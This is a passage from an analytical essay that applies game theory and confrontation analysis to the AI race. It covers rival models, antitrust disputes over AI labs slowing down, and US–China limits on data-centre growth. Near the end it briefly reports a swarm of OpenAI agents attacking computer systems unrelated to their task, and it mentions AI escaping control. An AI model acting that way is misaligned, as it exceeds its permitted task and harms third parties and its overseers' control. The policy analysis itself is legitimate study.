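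Tan contrasts this result with RAND's, in which a high enough cost makes cooperation stable. Tan's explanation is that RAND's countries choose before the race begins, while in Tan's model the rival is already accelerating. But c also stops mattering in RAND's model once the other country accelerates, so the results differ largely because of what a country believes about its rival. In the worked example, a country that sees only a 5 per cent chance that the other will hold back would hold back itself only if c were above 64.

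Tan also argues that "warning shots", meaning AI disasters too small to threaten human survival, won't slow the race. The hypergame supports only the weaker claim that they might not. If an accident convinced both states that c was 5 rather than 1, mutual restraint would become stable, but continued racing would be stable too. And if each state doubted that the other had drawn the same lesson, the result would be a case of mistaken suspicion.

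One of Tan's remedies, sharing the prize, is promising because it doesn't require the countries to agree about the danger. If the first country got 7 and the second 5, instead of 10 and 2, the switch point would fall to 0.8, so even a country that thought c = 1 would see the game as a stag hunt. That country would still need to be more than 80 per cent sure that its rival would hold back before doing so itself, and the countries would have to trust the winner to share.

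Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a more hopeful result by changing what caution achieves. Two states either race or pause on the way to superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in nearly all economically relevant fields. If the winner has raced, there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe, and if it has paused, there is none. A state that pauses therefore reduces the danger whenever it wins, even against a rival that races. Depending on the numbers, the states end up in one of four "worlds":

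| World | What the states do |
|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race |
| Trust | Both pause or both race, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Subversion | The state in the lead pauses and the other races |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause |

Roussel and colleagues' formulas give two thresholds for two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest with little technological uncertainty. Both states race if each thinks a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Above about 8.9 times, both pause, whatever each expects of the other. Between these thresholds, they are in the Trust world. Roussel and colleagues note that decisions depend on perceptions, but they assume a catastrophe is equally bad for both states and leave differing beliefs for future work.

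In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find a similar pattern for two AI companies that can change speed at any time. The danger depends on how far the more advanced company has moved beyond a safety threshold, which rises steadily as safety research progresses. At low risk, racing is an equilibrium but lasting joint restraint is not. At intermediate risk, racing and slowing down to let safety catch up are both equilibria. At high risk, only slowing down is an equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

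They also show that restraint is harder to sustain if a company can hide new capabilities for a while, because it can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

Two governments could therefore agree that the danger was enormous and still choose differently. One persuaded by Tan would see no point in pausing alone, while one persuaded by Roussel and colleagues might pause whatever its rival did.

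### Analysts describe different games

Writers in 2025 and 2026 also disagree about what the options are. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND publication, starts with a game in which the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating but each does best by sabotaging the other. Pre-emptive strikes, repeated play and the prospect of decisive new weapons all make the rivalry worse. Root finds that only the build-up of shared dangers, such as AI that escapes control, could create conditions for cooperation. Abraham and colleagues, by contrast, find that repeated play can help countries cooperate.

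Sabotage matters in a hypergame because one side may not have thought of it. A government planning only how fast to develop AI faces a strategic surprise if its rival is planning to disable its data centres. To prevent this sort of conflict, other analysts add options besides accelerating or staying at baseline. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) proposes mutual restraint and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that the United States should concentrate on surviving the transition to AGI instead of trying to win the race or slow it down.

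Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, argue that AI competition is a stag hunt. They point out that a company can shut foreigners out of its AI models, but that one person's use of a model barely reduces what is left for others. That is a good reason to expect gains from trade, but it doesn't show that the game is a stag hunt, because that depends on how the countries rank the outcomes. Their "stag" is commercial gains and the avoidance of dangerous mistakes, whereas the stag in the worked example is slower development of AGI.

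*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post, comes closer to the worked example. In its model, the race is a prisoner's dilemma when the chance of catastrophe is low and a stag hunt when it is higher. If a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, the switch comes at a 10 per cent chance. How bad it would be to lose the race does not affect the switch, because the alternative to building superintelligence is that nobody builds it. In RAND's model someone always develops AGI, so the value of second place does matter. Both games can be stag hunts, but "cooperate" means stopping in the post's game and carrying on carefully in RAND's.

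In *The Great AI Game*, Späth (2026) argues that different countries are playing different games. In Späth's account, the United States and China are in a true race for the most advanced AI, while other countries can get AI that is good enough for their purposes without building their own leading models. Späth argues that most states "play the wrong game" by trying to compete at the top. But Späth also reports that freely available models keep closing the gap with the leaders within months. If that continues, being second may not be so bad for the United States or China either, and their contest would be less of a race than Späth suggests.

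Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* presents the United States as investing in an arms race while China increasingly competes to spread its technology and attract users, a contest that can have many winners. If this is right, an American negotiator who proposes slowing the development of AGI might be asking China to give up something it values much less than Washington assumes.

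*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* also contains conflicting views. Sarah Kreps argues that a fast, open race could be safer than a long period in which nobody knows how far the other competitors have got. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that speed is the problem because competitors cut corners on safety. RAND's model can represent Brundage's worry as a high value of c, but it has no parameter for the danger Kreps sees in going slowly.

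### What governments believe

All this shows that informed people see different games. To show that governments do too, an analyst needs evidence about the governments themselves, and most of that evidence supports more than one reading.

The Internet Governance Project (2026) argues that American policy combines two conflicting stories, one that AI might cause a catastrophe and one that America must beat China. It sees the Trump administration as wavering between them. The first two events in this table come from its account, and the third comes from Babic and Wong.

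| What the US government did | One reading | Another reading |
|---|---|---|
| In June 2026, an executive order asked companies for up to 30 days' access to powerful models before wider release | Officials fear what the models could do | Officials want early use of new capabilities |
| Ten days later, it barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models, then lifted the ban on 30 June | The models seemed too dangerous to spread | The models seemed too valuable to share |
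| In December 2025, it allowed Nvidia to sell more advanced chips to China for a 25 per cent fee | Officials thought the lead over China mattered less than the revenue | Officials thought China's dependence on American chips would protect the lead |

In terms of the RAND model, the first reading of the June events suggests a high c and the second a high A − B. The government may have held both views. Since the game depends only on which side of the switch-point formula is larger, the actions don't show whether the United States saw a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt.

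Official statements have a different weakness, because governments write them to influence others. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI's Great Power Paradox* contrasts the two countries' published plans. China calls for global AI governance through the United Nations, while the United States promises to cut "bureaucratic red tape and onerous regulation". China might take its position because it is worried about AI, or because it hopes global rules would slow the Americans down. The forum post notes that Xi Jinping, China's leader, has mentioned the risk of losing control of AI, but its author admits not knowing what to make of the remark.

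Commentators often say what governments think. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* asserts that Washington and Beijing both understand that the technology is unsafe but race because each is more afraid of the other getting there first. *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, states that many decision-makers in both countries see themselves as locked in a struggle for AI advantage. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* counters that the American story of the race may rest on misconceptions about China's priorities. These claims can't all go into a hypergame as facts. Mueller's suggestion about China is easier to use because he presents it only as a possibility.

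Roussel and colleagues offer more evidence than most. They cite open letters from researchers, polls of Americans, the new AI safety institutes, and the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, in which 28 countries raised concerns about catastrophic risks. They conclude that the perceived harm from losing control is rising. The evidence supports that conclusion for researchers and parts of the public, but it is weaker for governments, which can sign a declaration or fund an institute while giving up little. It also can't show whether any government thinks the harm is great enough to hold back.

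The countries' actions don't show what they believe about the risk either. In the worked example, both countries race if both think c = 1. They also race if both think c = 5 but don't trust each other, or if only one is worried and knows that it is alone. An analyst who sees two countries racing therefore can't conclude from that alone that neither fears the danger.

### Using the model without the numbers

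No government is likely to tell an analyst its value of c, and few officials would think in those terms. Two questions are enough to place a client in one of the three hypergames:

- If you were certain that the other side would hold back, would you?
- Would the other side say yes to that question?

In the example, a state stays at baseline only if it answers yes to both questions. Each state has four possible pairs of answers, so there are 16 combinations. Both states stay at baseline in one of these, only one does in six, and both race in nine. These counts are not probabilities, because nothing suggests that the combinations are equally likely, but they show that mutual restraint requires four separate beliefs, two held by each state.

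The answers may also differ within one government. Defence officials might say no to the first question while scientific advisers say yes, and a single answer for "the United States" would hide that disagreement. Roussel and colleagues add that a ruling party facing an election may give more weight to short-term gains than the country would. An analyst can put the questions to several departments separately and build a version of the hypergame for each. The answers should also be dated, because policy can change quickly. In June 2026 the American government announced a voluntary review of new models, banned foreign access to two of them, and lifted the ban, all within 28 days.

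The model also can't be used to determine whose estimate of the danger is right. In the hidden disagreement, the confident state races alone. If the true value of c is 1, the cautious state has given up a good chance at the prize and gets 1.8, when racing would have brought it 5. If the true value is 5, the confident state gets 4.2 instead of the 8.2 it expected, when mutual restraint would have brought it 6. The hypergame predicts the same choices in both cases. To find out which case they are in, the governments need evidence about AI systems themselves, not just a better picture of each other's beliefs.

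## Confrontation analysis of a dispute among AI labs and governments

An options board, unlike a hypergame, doesn't require guesses about what a government privately believes about AI. In September 2026, American AI companies and officials argued publicly about whether to slow the development of the most advanced AI and whether rival companies could lawfully agree to do so. Their statements would fill most of a board. The United States and China have said much less about limiting AI together, so a board for the two countries would be mostly blank.

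### What each side said

Four people who pay for AI subscriptions took the argument to court on 18 September, suing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI for allegedly agreeing to slow down. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reported for the Associated Press that the subscribers object to rivals slowing down by agreement, which they say reduces what customers get for their money, but not to a company slowing down on its own. Their case rests on section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American antitrust law against agreements that restrain trade.

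The subscribers' lawyers worked from much the same material as a confrontation analyst would. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the complaint contains no internal documents or confidential witnesses, only executives' public statements and press reports. It alleges a deal "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". These are the main statements, with some later ones:

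| Date in 2026 | Speaker | What the speaker conveyed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September | Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive | Companies must slow down, Anthropic will admit outside evaluators, and the government should issue a narrow antitrust waiver for some safety talks |
| 12 September | Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive | OpenAI will do the same and match the promise on evaluators |
| 14 September | Altman | OpenAI would welcome federal safety requirements but need not wait for them, or for an exemption, to begin |
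| 15 September | Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief | OpenAI has already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks |
| 15 September | Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | People should be suspicious of companies that want both regulation and an exemption |
| September | Josh Hawley, a Republican senator | He will never agree to an exemption, because the companies could collude |
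| September | President Donald Trump | He rejects the calls for regulation |
| 29 September | The White House and six AI companies | They agree on voluntary internal controls, audits and board oversight |
| 30 November | Amodei | Congress should pass a law that includes speed limits, and Anthropic will start with a short waiting period of its own |

Amodei proposed a three-step plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Each company would first give outside evaluators the same access an employee has. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on pace, and finally governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Constantin reported Altman's replies in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (2026) and, three days later, in *Sam Altman* (2026). In the second report, Altman said that OpenAI now writes a safety case, a documented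 argument that the work is safe enough, before any training run it expects to raise capabilities significantly.

### The board

The board below shows the dispute in early December 2026. It leaves out Google and SpaceXAI, although their leaders also backed Amodei's proposal. A fuller version would need both, because either could wreck a joint slowdown by continuing at full speed. Each question mark has the doubter's name beside it, and "analyst's" marks a doubt the analyst has inferred.

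| Option | Stated intentions | Anthropic's position | OpenAI's position | US government's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government: grant a narrow antitrust waiver | No | Yes | Open | No |
| US government: back a binding safety law | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| US government: sue over a joint slowdown | Open | No | Open | Open |
| Anthropic: slow its own development | Yes ? (OpenAI, analyst's) | Yes | Yes | No |
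| Anthropic: keep talks with rivals to safety | Yes ? (US government) | Yes | Open | Yes |
| OpenAI: slow its own development | Yes ? (Anthropic, analyst's) | Yes | Yes | No |
| OpenAI: start joint safety work without a waiver | Yes | Open | Yes | Open |
| OpenAI: admit outside evaluators | Yes | Yes | Yes | Open |

The government's "No" to a waiver is the least certain entry. Hawley is only one senator, and Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, reported that Ferguson told his audience he was giving a personal opinion. The best support for the entry is a Law360 headline, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, according to which the administration dismissed the request as an attempt to keep competitors out. Because a dismissal is not quite a refusal, a stricter analyst could enter "Open" instead. The two sides may also be arguing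 about different requests, since Law360 describes the companies as seeking a "broad exemption", while Amodei asked for a narrow waiver.

OpenAI's position on the waiver is open because Altman said only that OpenAI need not wait for one. The government's intention to sue is open because officials attacked the request for an exemption but did not make clear what they would do to companies that coordinated without it.

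The government's opposition to a slowdown is easier to support with evidence. Huamani reported that Trump has called efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy" and that his administration wants American companies to outpace Chinese ones. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms of the September accord as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The evidence that OpenAI wants others to slow down comes partly from its researcher Jakub Pachocki, whom Sloan (2026) quotes in *Pacing consensus* as hoping that voluntary slowdowns will become common.

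Only one of the three doubts is on record. Amodei's request implied a promise to use the waiver only for safety talks. Hawley said the companies could use such talks to stifle competition, and Ferguson, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, questioned their sincerity. The analyst inferred the other two doubts from a July 2026 statement in which senior employees of several AI companies acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. If their own staff feel that pressure, each company has reason to wonder how long the other will resist it, though neither has said so.

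### Finding the dilemmas

Eight options and three characters require 16 comparisons between an owner's intention and another character's position. Eight of them produce a dilemma.

| Option | Who has the dilemma | Dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Grant a waiver | Anthropic | Persuasion, with the US government |
| Back a safety law | Anthropic | Persuasion, with the US government |
| Back a safety law | OpenAI | Persuasion, with the US government |
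| Anthropic slows down | US government | Persuasion, with Anthropic |
| Anthropic slows down | OpenAI | Trust, with Anthropic (inferred) |
| Anthropic keeps talks to safety | US government | Trust, with Anthropic |
| OpenAI slows down | US government | Persuasion, with OpenAI |
| OpenAI slows down | Anthropic | Trust, with OpenAI (inferred) |

The search finds five persuasion entries, matching the five intentions that go against another character's position, with the safety law counted twice. The other three options produce nothing. The search leaves out the possible lawsuit because the government hasn't said whether it would sue. Under the alternative rule for undeclared intentions, Anthropic would also have a persuasion dilemma over the lawsuit.

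On the board, the two companies have no persuasion dilemma with each other, although news reports contrast Amodei's wish for a waiver with Altman's refusal to wait for one. The two men may have been talking about different things. Amodei wanted the waiver for "certain kinds of safety conversations", and he wrote in his essay that some forms of coordination on pace raise legal problems. Altman wanted to start "the work of providing this confidence", which could mean writing safety cases and sharing test methods. A mediator could ask Altman whether OpenAI would discuss limits on pace without legal protection. If it would not, the companies also agree about the waiver.

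The board also has no rejection dilemmas, because nobody has made a threat that another party doubts. All five persuasion entries are in position mode, meaning that the government opposes a slowdown because it doesn't want one, not to gain leverage over something else. Anthropic's advisers would therefore be wrong to treat this opposition as a bluff and wait for the government to back down.

The result depends on the analyst's two doubts. Without them, Anthropic and OpenAI have no dilemmas with each other, and the whole dispute is between the companies and the government. The blank spaces also affect the result. If officials think the companies will never really slow down, the government loses its two persuasion dilemmas and each company gains a rejection dilemma with the government.

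### Three ways out

The government's recorded doubt about safety talks is that they would turn into collusion. To address this, an official could attend, with the power to stop any discussion of prices or release dates. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse, yet they too propose a way to structure safety talks. The companies may not need a new law for this. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes offer various degrees of protection and oversight. The antitrust agencies could also issue clearer guidance, an option that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors to weigh against relying on existing law.

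If supervision convinced the government, its trust dilemma would end and Anthropic could settle for guidance instead of a waiver. But the meeting would still be about slowing down, so the government's two persuasion dilemmas would remain. The talks might survive if they covered only less contentious work. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists joint safety testing, information sharing and pooled resources among the ways companies could collaborate.

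Guidance would also add new characters to the board. It does not stop private citizens from suing, so the companies would have a persuasion dilemma with the subscribers. An American waiver would not protect the companies abroad either, and Constantin notes that they have nobody in Europe to ask for one.

Anthropic could give up on the waiver, and each company could slow down alone, which the subscribers say they would accept. Anthropic's persuasion dilemma with the government would then concern only the safety law. The companies' trust dilemmas would matter more, because each would be weakening its competitive position without an agreement to protect it.

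If both companies admit outside evaluators and let them publish, each can learn whether the other is keeping its word without the two having to talk. Anthropic has already begun working with embedded evaluators, as Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). But if evaluators found that Anthropic had barely slowed down, the "Yes" in its row would become a "No", and OpenAI would face a persuasion dilemma instead of a trust dilemma.

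The lawsuit makes promises harder to support in public. Lehane's remark that the companies had worked together for weeks made OpenAI's cooperation more believable, but the complaint cites it as confirmation of an illegal agreement. The complaint also treats Amodei's request for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew their conduct was legally risky. Executives who read it may say less, which would leave more entries open on the next board.

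Six companies signed the White House accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its terms as voluntary, but the government was considering giving them legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Turning the accord into law would change the government's "No" to a binding law into a "Yes", and both companies would lose their persuasion dilemmas over that option.

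They might then disagree about what the law should contain. Amodei's November essay asks for risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own development, and a way to pace the whole industry. A law based on the accord could omit the last two, leaving Anthropic with a new persuasion dilemma over speed limits. State law could create another. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as wanting any federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed. If the administration offered a law on condition that it replaced state rules, Anthropic would have to decide whether to accept it, while OpenAI might accept.

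Supervised talks are the best place to start because they address the only doubt anyone has expressed and require little of anyone involved. But they would do the least to change the pace of AI development, since the government could supervise every meeting and still oppose the agreement the companies wanted.

### The United States and China

A table for a mutual limit on AI development needs only two rows. The American entries come from the administration's statements about outpacing China. China's entries are left open because its call for global AI governance through the United Nations doesn't commit China to limiting its own development.

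| Option | Stated intentions | US position | China's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States: limit its AI development | No | No | Open |
| China: limit its AI development | Open | Open | Open |

The search finds no dilemmas only because the two governments have said so little. The theorem that characters without dilemmas have a trusted agreement doesn't apply while their intentions are open. The nearest thing to common ground is a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which the White House took steps to set up with China around a state visit in September 2026. Amodei welcomed it in a footnote to his second essay.

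Several writers have proposed going further. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, much longer than America's lead over China, so a slowdown by American companies alone would not be enough. Lifland wants the United States to pause first, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China seems determined to race regardless, Lifland would have the United States resume as slowly as it can without losing, while trying to slow China down. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* suggests a simpler deal that would limit how many gigawatts of new data centres each country may build.

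A limit of this kind is a good test of what verification can do. Suppose a future American government proposes it to China, and each country can reliably check what the other is building. The table shows three ways China might respond.

| China's response | Dilemmas without verification | Dilemmas with verification |
|---|---|---|
| China refuses, and the United States believes it | United States: persuasion | United States: persuasion |
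| China refuses, but the United States thinks it is bluffing | China: rejection | United States: persuasion |
| China accepts, but each country doubts the other | Both: trust | None |

In the first case, inspectors or satellites would confirm that China was building data centres above the limit, as the United States already expected, but this would give China no reason to stop. In the second, verification would remove the American doubt, so the United States would face the problem instead of China, and it would be no closer to being solved. Verification would remove the dilemmas only in the third case, where both countries want the same agreement.

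A government may, however, refuse a limit because it expects the other side to cheat. In that case, the apparent persuasion dilemma is partly a trust problem, and an offer of verification could change the government's position. The hypergame's first question, whether the government would hold back if it were certain that the other side would, can show whether this is so. A government that would hold back may accept a limit that comes with a good inspection plan, but one that would not needs a different reason to accept, such as new evidence about the danger or a share of the benefits.

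Verification also can't make a poorly chosen limit work. Continuations argues that AI systems would need a great deal of new computing capacity to improve themselves, so even a rough limit on electrical power would cause a significant delay. But better chips and methods can let developers do more with the same amount of power. Inspectors might truthfully report that both countries were within the limit while AI advanced almost as fast as before.

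Amodei's proposal shows how hard the persuasion would be. He wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls", and says that authoritarian states must not build AI first. Chinese negotiators could reasonably ask whether the purpose was to make AI safer or to keep China behind. Bennett's point about threats applies here, since a party that portrays its opponent as dangerous will struggle to explain why it also wants a deal. Lifland's first step, an American pause, would be better evidence of a concern for safety than any statement, but the United States would be giving up something it could have offered in exchange.

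### How well the method fits

The method suits the American dispute because many of the participants explain themselves in public. Their statements fill 24 of the 32 entries on the first board. For the United States and China, public statements fill only two of six entries, and an analyst's guesses at the other four would reflect what American writers expect of Beijing.

Yes/no options don't show how much each side is offering. In his second essay, Amodei promised that for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research on making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this hopelessly small, and supposes that six more generations of models might be enough to reach dangerous levels of capability. Six waiting periods come to 84 days, and the delay could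 be shorter because researchers can go on using older models. In September, Amodei had written about the value of gaining "an extra year or two". The comparison isn't entirely fair, because he called the waiting period only a first small step, but the entry on the board would be "Yes" for either amount. Analysts could split the option into a short delay and a long one.

The characters are also less united internally than their columns suggest. Congress would have to pass an exemption, the FTC and the Justice Department enforce antitrust law, and the president can change the administration's position with a social media post. Hawley's refusal matters more if the companies need a new law than if guidance is enough. An analyst advising Anthropic should probably split "US government" into the White House, Congress and the antitrust agencies, since each has an option that could stop a deal.

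Stated positions also change over time. In June 2026, Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated and verified pause. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, thought antitrust law might prevent such a pause. By the end of November, Amodei was calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". A board without dates could show Anthropic as holding both views at once.

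Some of the statements had other audiences. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that when Amodei called for a slowdown, Anthropic was winning the race, preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. A slowdown that every rival had to join might suit the company in front. Trump's attacks on regulation are partly addressed to voters. An analyst still has to include such statements on the board, but can give more weight to those that require the speaker to give something up. For example, a speaker gives up more by admitting outside evaluators than by praising the idea of a federal framework.

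This analysis does not measure how dangerous AI is. Amodei was alarmed when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Trump dismisses such warnings. The board reduces their disagreement to a "Yes" and a "No" in the same row, and the dilemmas are the same whoever is right. The characters could also remove every dilemma by agreeing on a 14-day delay that everyone believed would happen, even if the danger required ten years.

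### Who could use such a board, and how it could do harm

A negotiator for Anthropic could use the first board to prepare for a meeting with the FTC. Based on it, the negotiator might leave the dangers of AI for later and start with who would attend the safety talks, what they could not discuss and who would keep the record. A congressional policy team could add a draft bill as a new row, fill in each company's position and see which dilemmas would remain under the bill.

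The second board is nearly empty, so mediators in unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts could use its open entries as a list of questions to ask. The experts can't commit their governments, but they may know whether an official would reject any limit or only one without inspections. The mediators would keep the board confidential.

Written boards are especially risky for American companies because the other side in a lawsuit can demand internal documents. A table of rivals' promises to slow down would be useful evidence for the subscribers' lawyers, so a company's own lawyers should approve the exercise before anyone draws a board. The subscribers' complaint also raises a fairness problem. A consultant who helps Anthropic and OpenAI trust each other is helping competitors keep to an arrangement that affects customers and smaller companies, who have no column on the board.

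A board can also harden positions. If Anthropic's team writes "No" beside the waiver because of a personal remark by Ferguson, it may start planning for a fight over a decision that nobody has made. Officials who learned of the plan could then feel they had to defend the refusal. Marking uncertain entries as open and asking about them before acting reduces this risk.

The most dangerous lesson a government could take from the method is how to make threats credible. Suppose the United States threatens to race ahead unless China accepts the limit on data centres, and China doesn't believe it. The United States then faces a rejection dilemma. One standard way out is to make the threat believable, perhaps by signing construction contracts that would be ruinous to cancel. If China still refuses, the United States has committed itself to the race that the limit was supposed to prevent, and China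 has good reason to sign contracts of its own. An adviser should first look for an offer that would make the threat unnecessary. If the client still wants to make the threat, the adviser should insist on a version that the client can withdraw.
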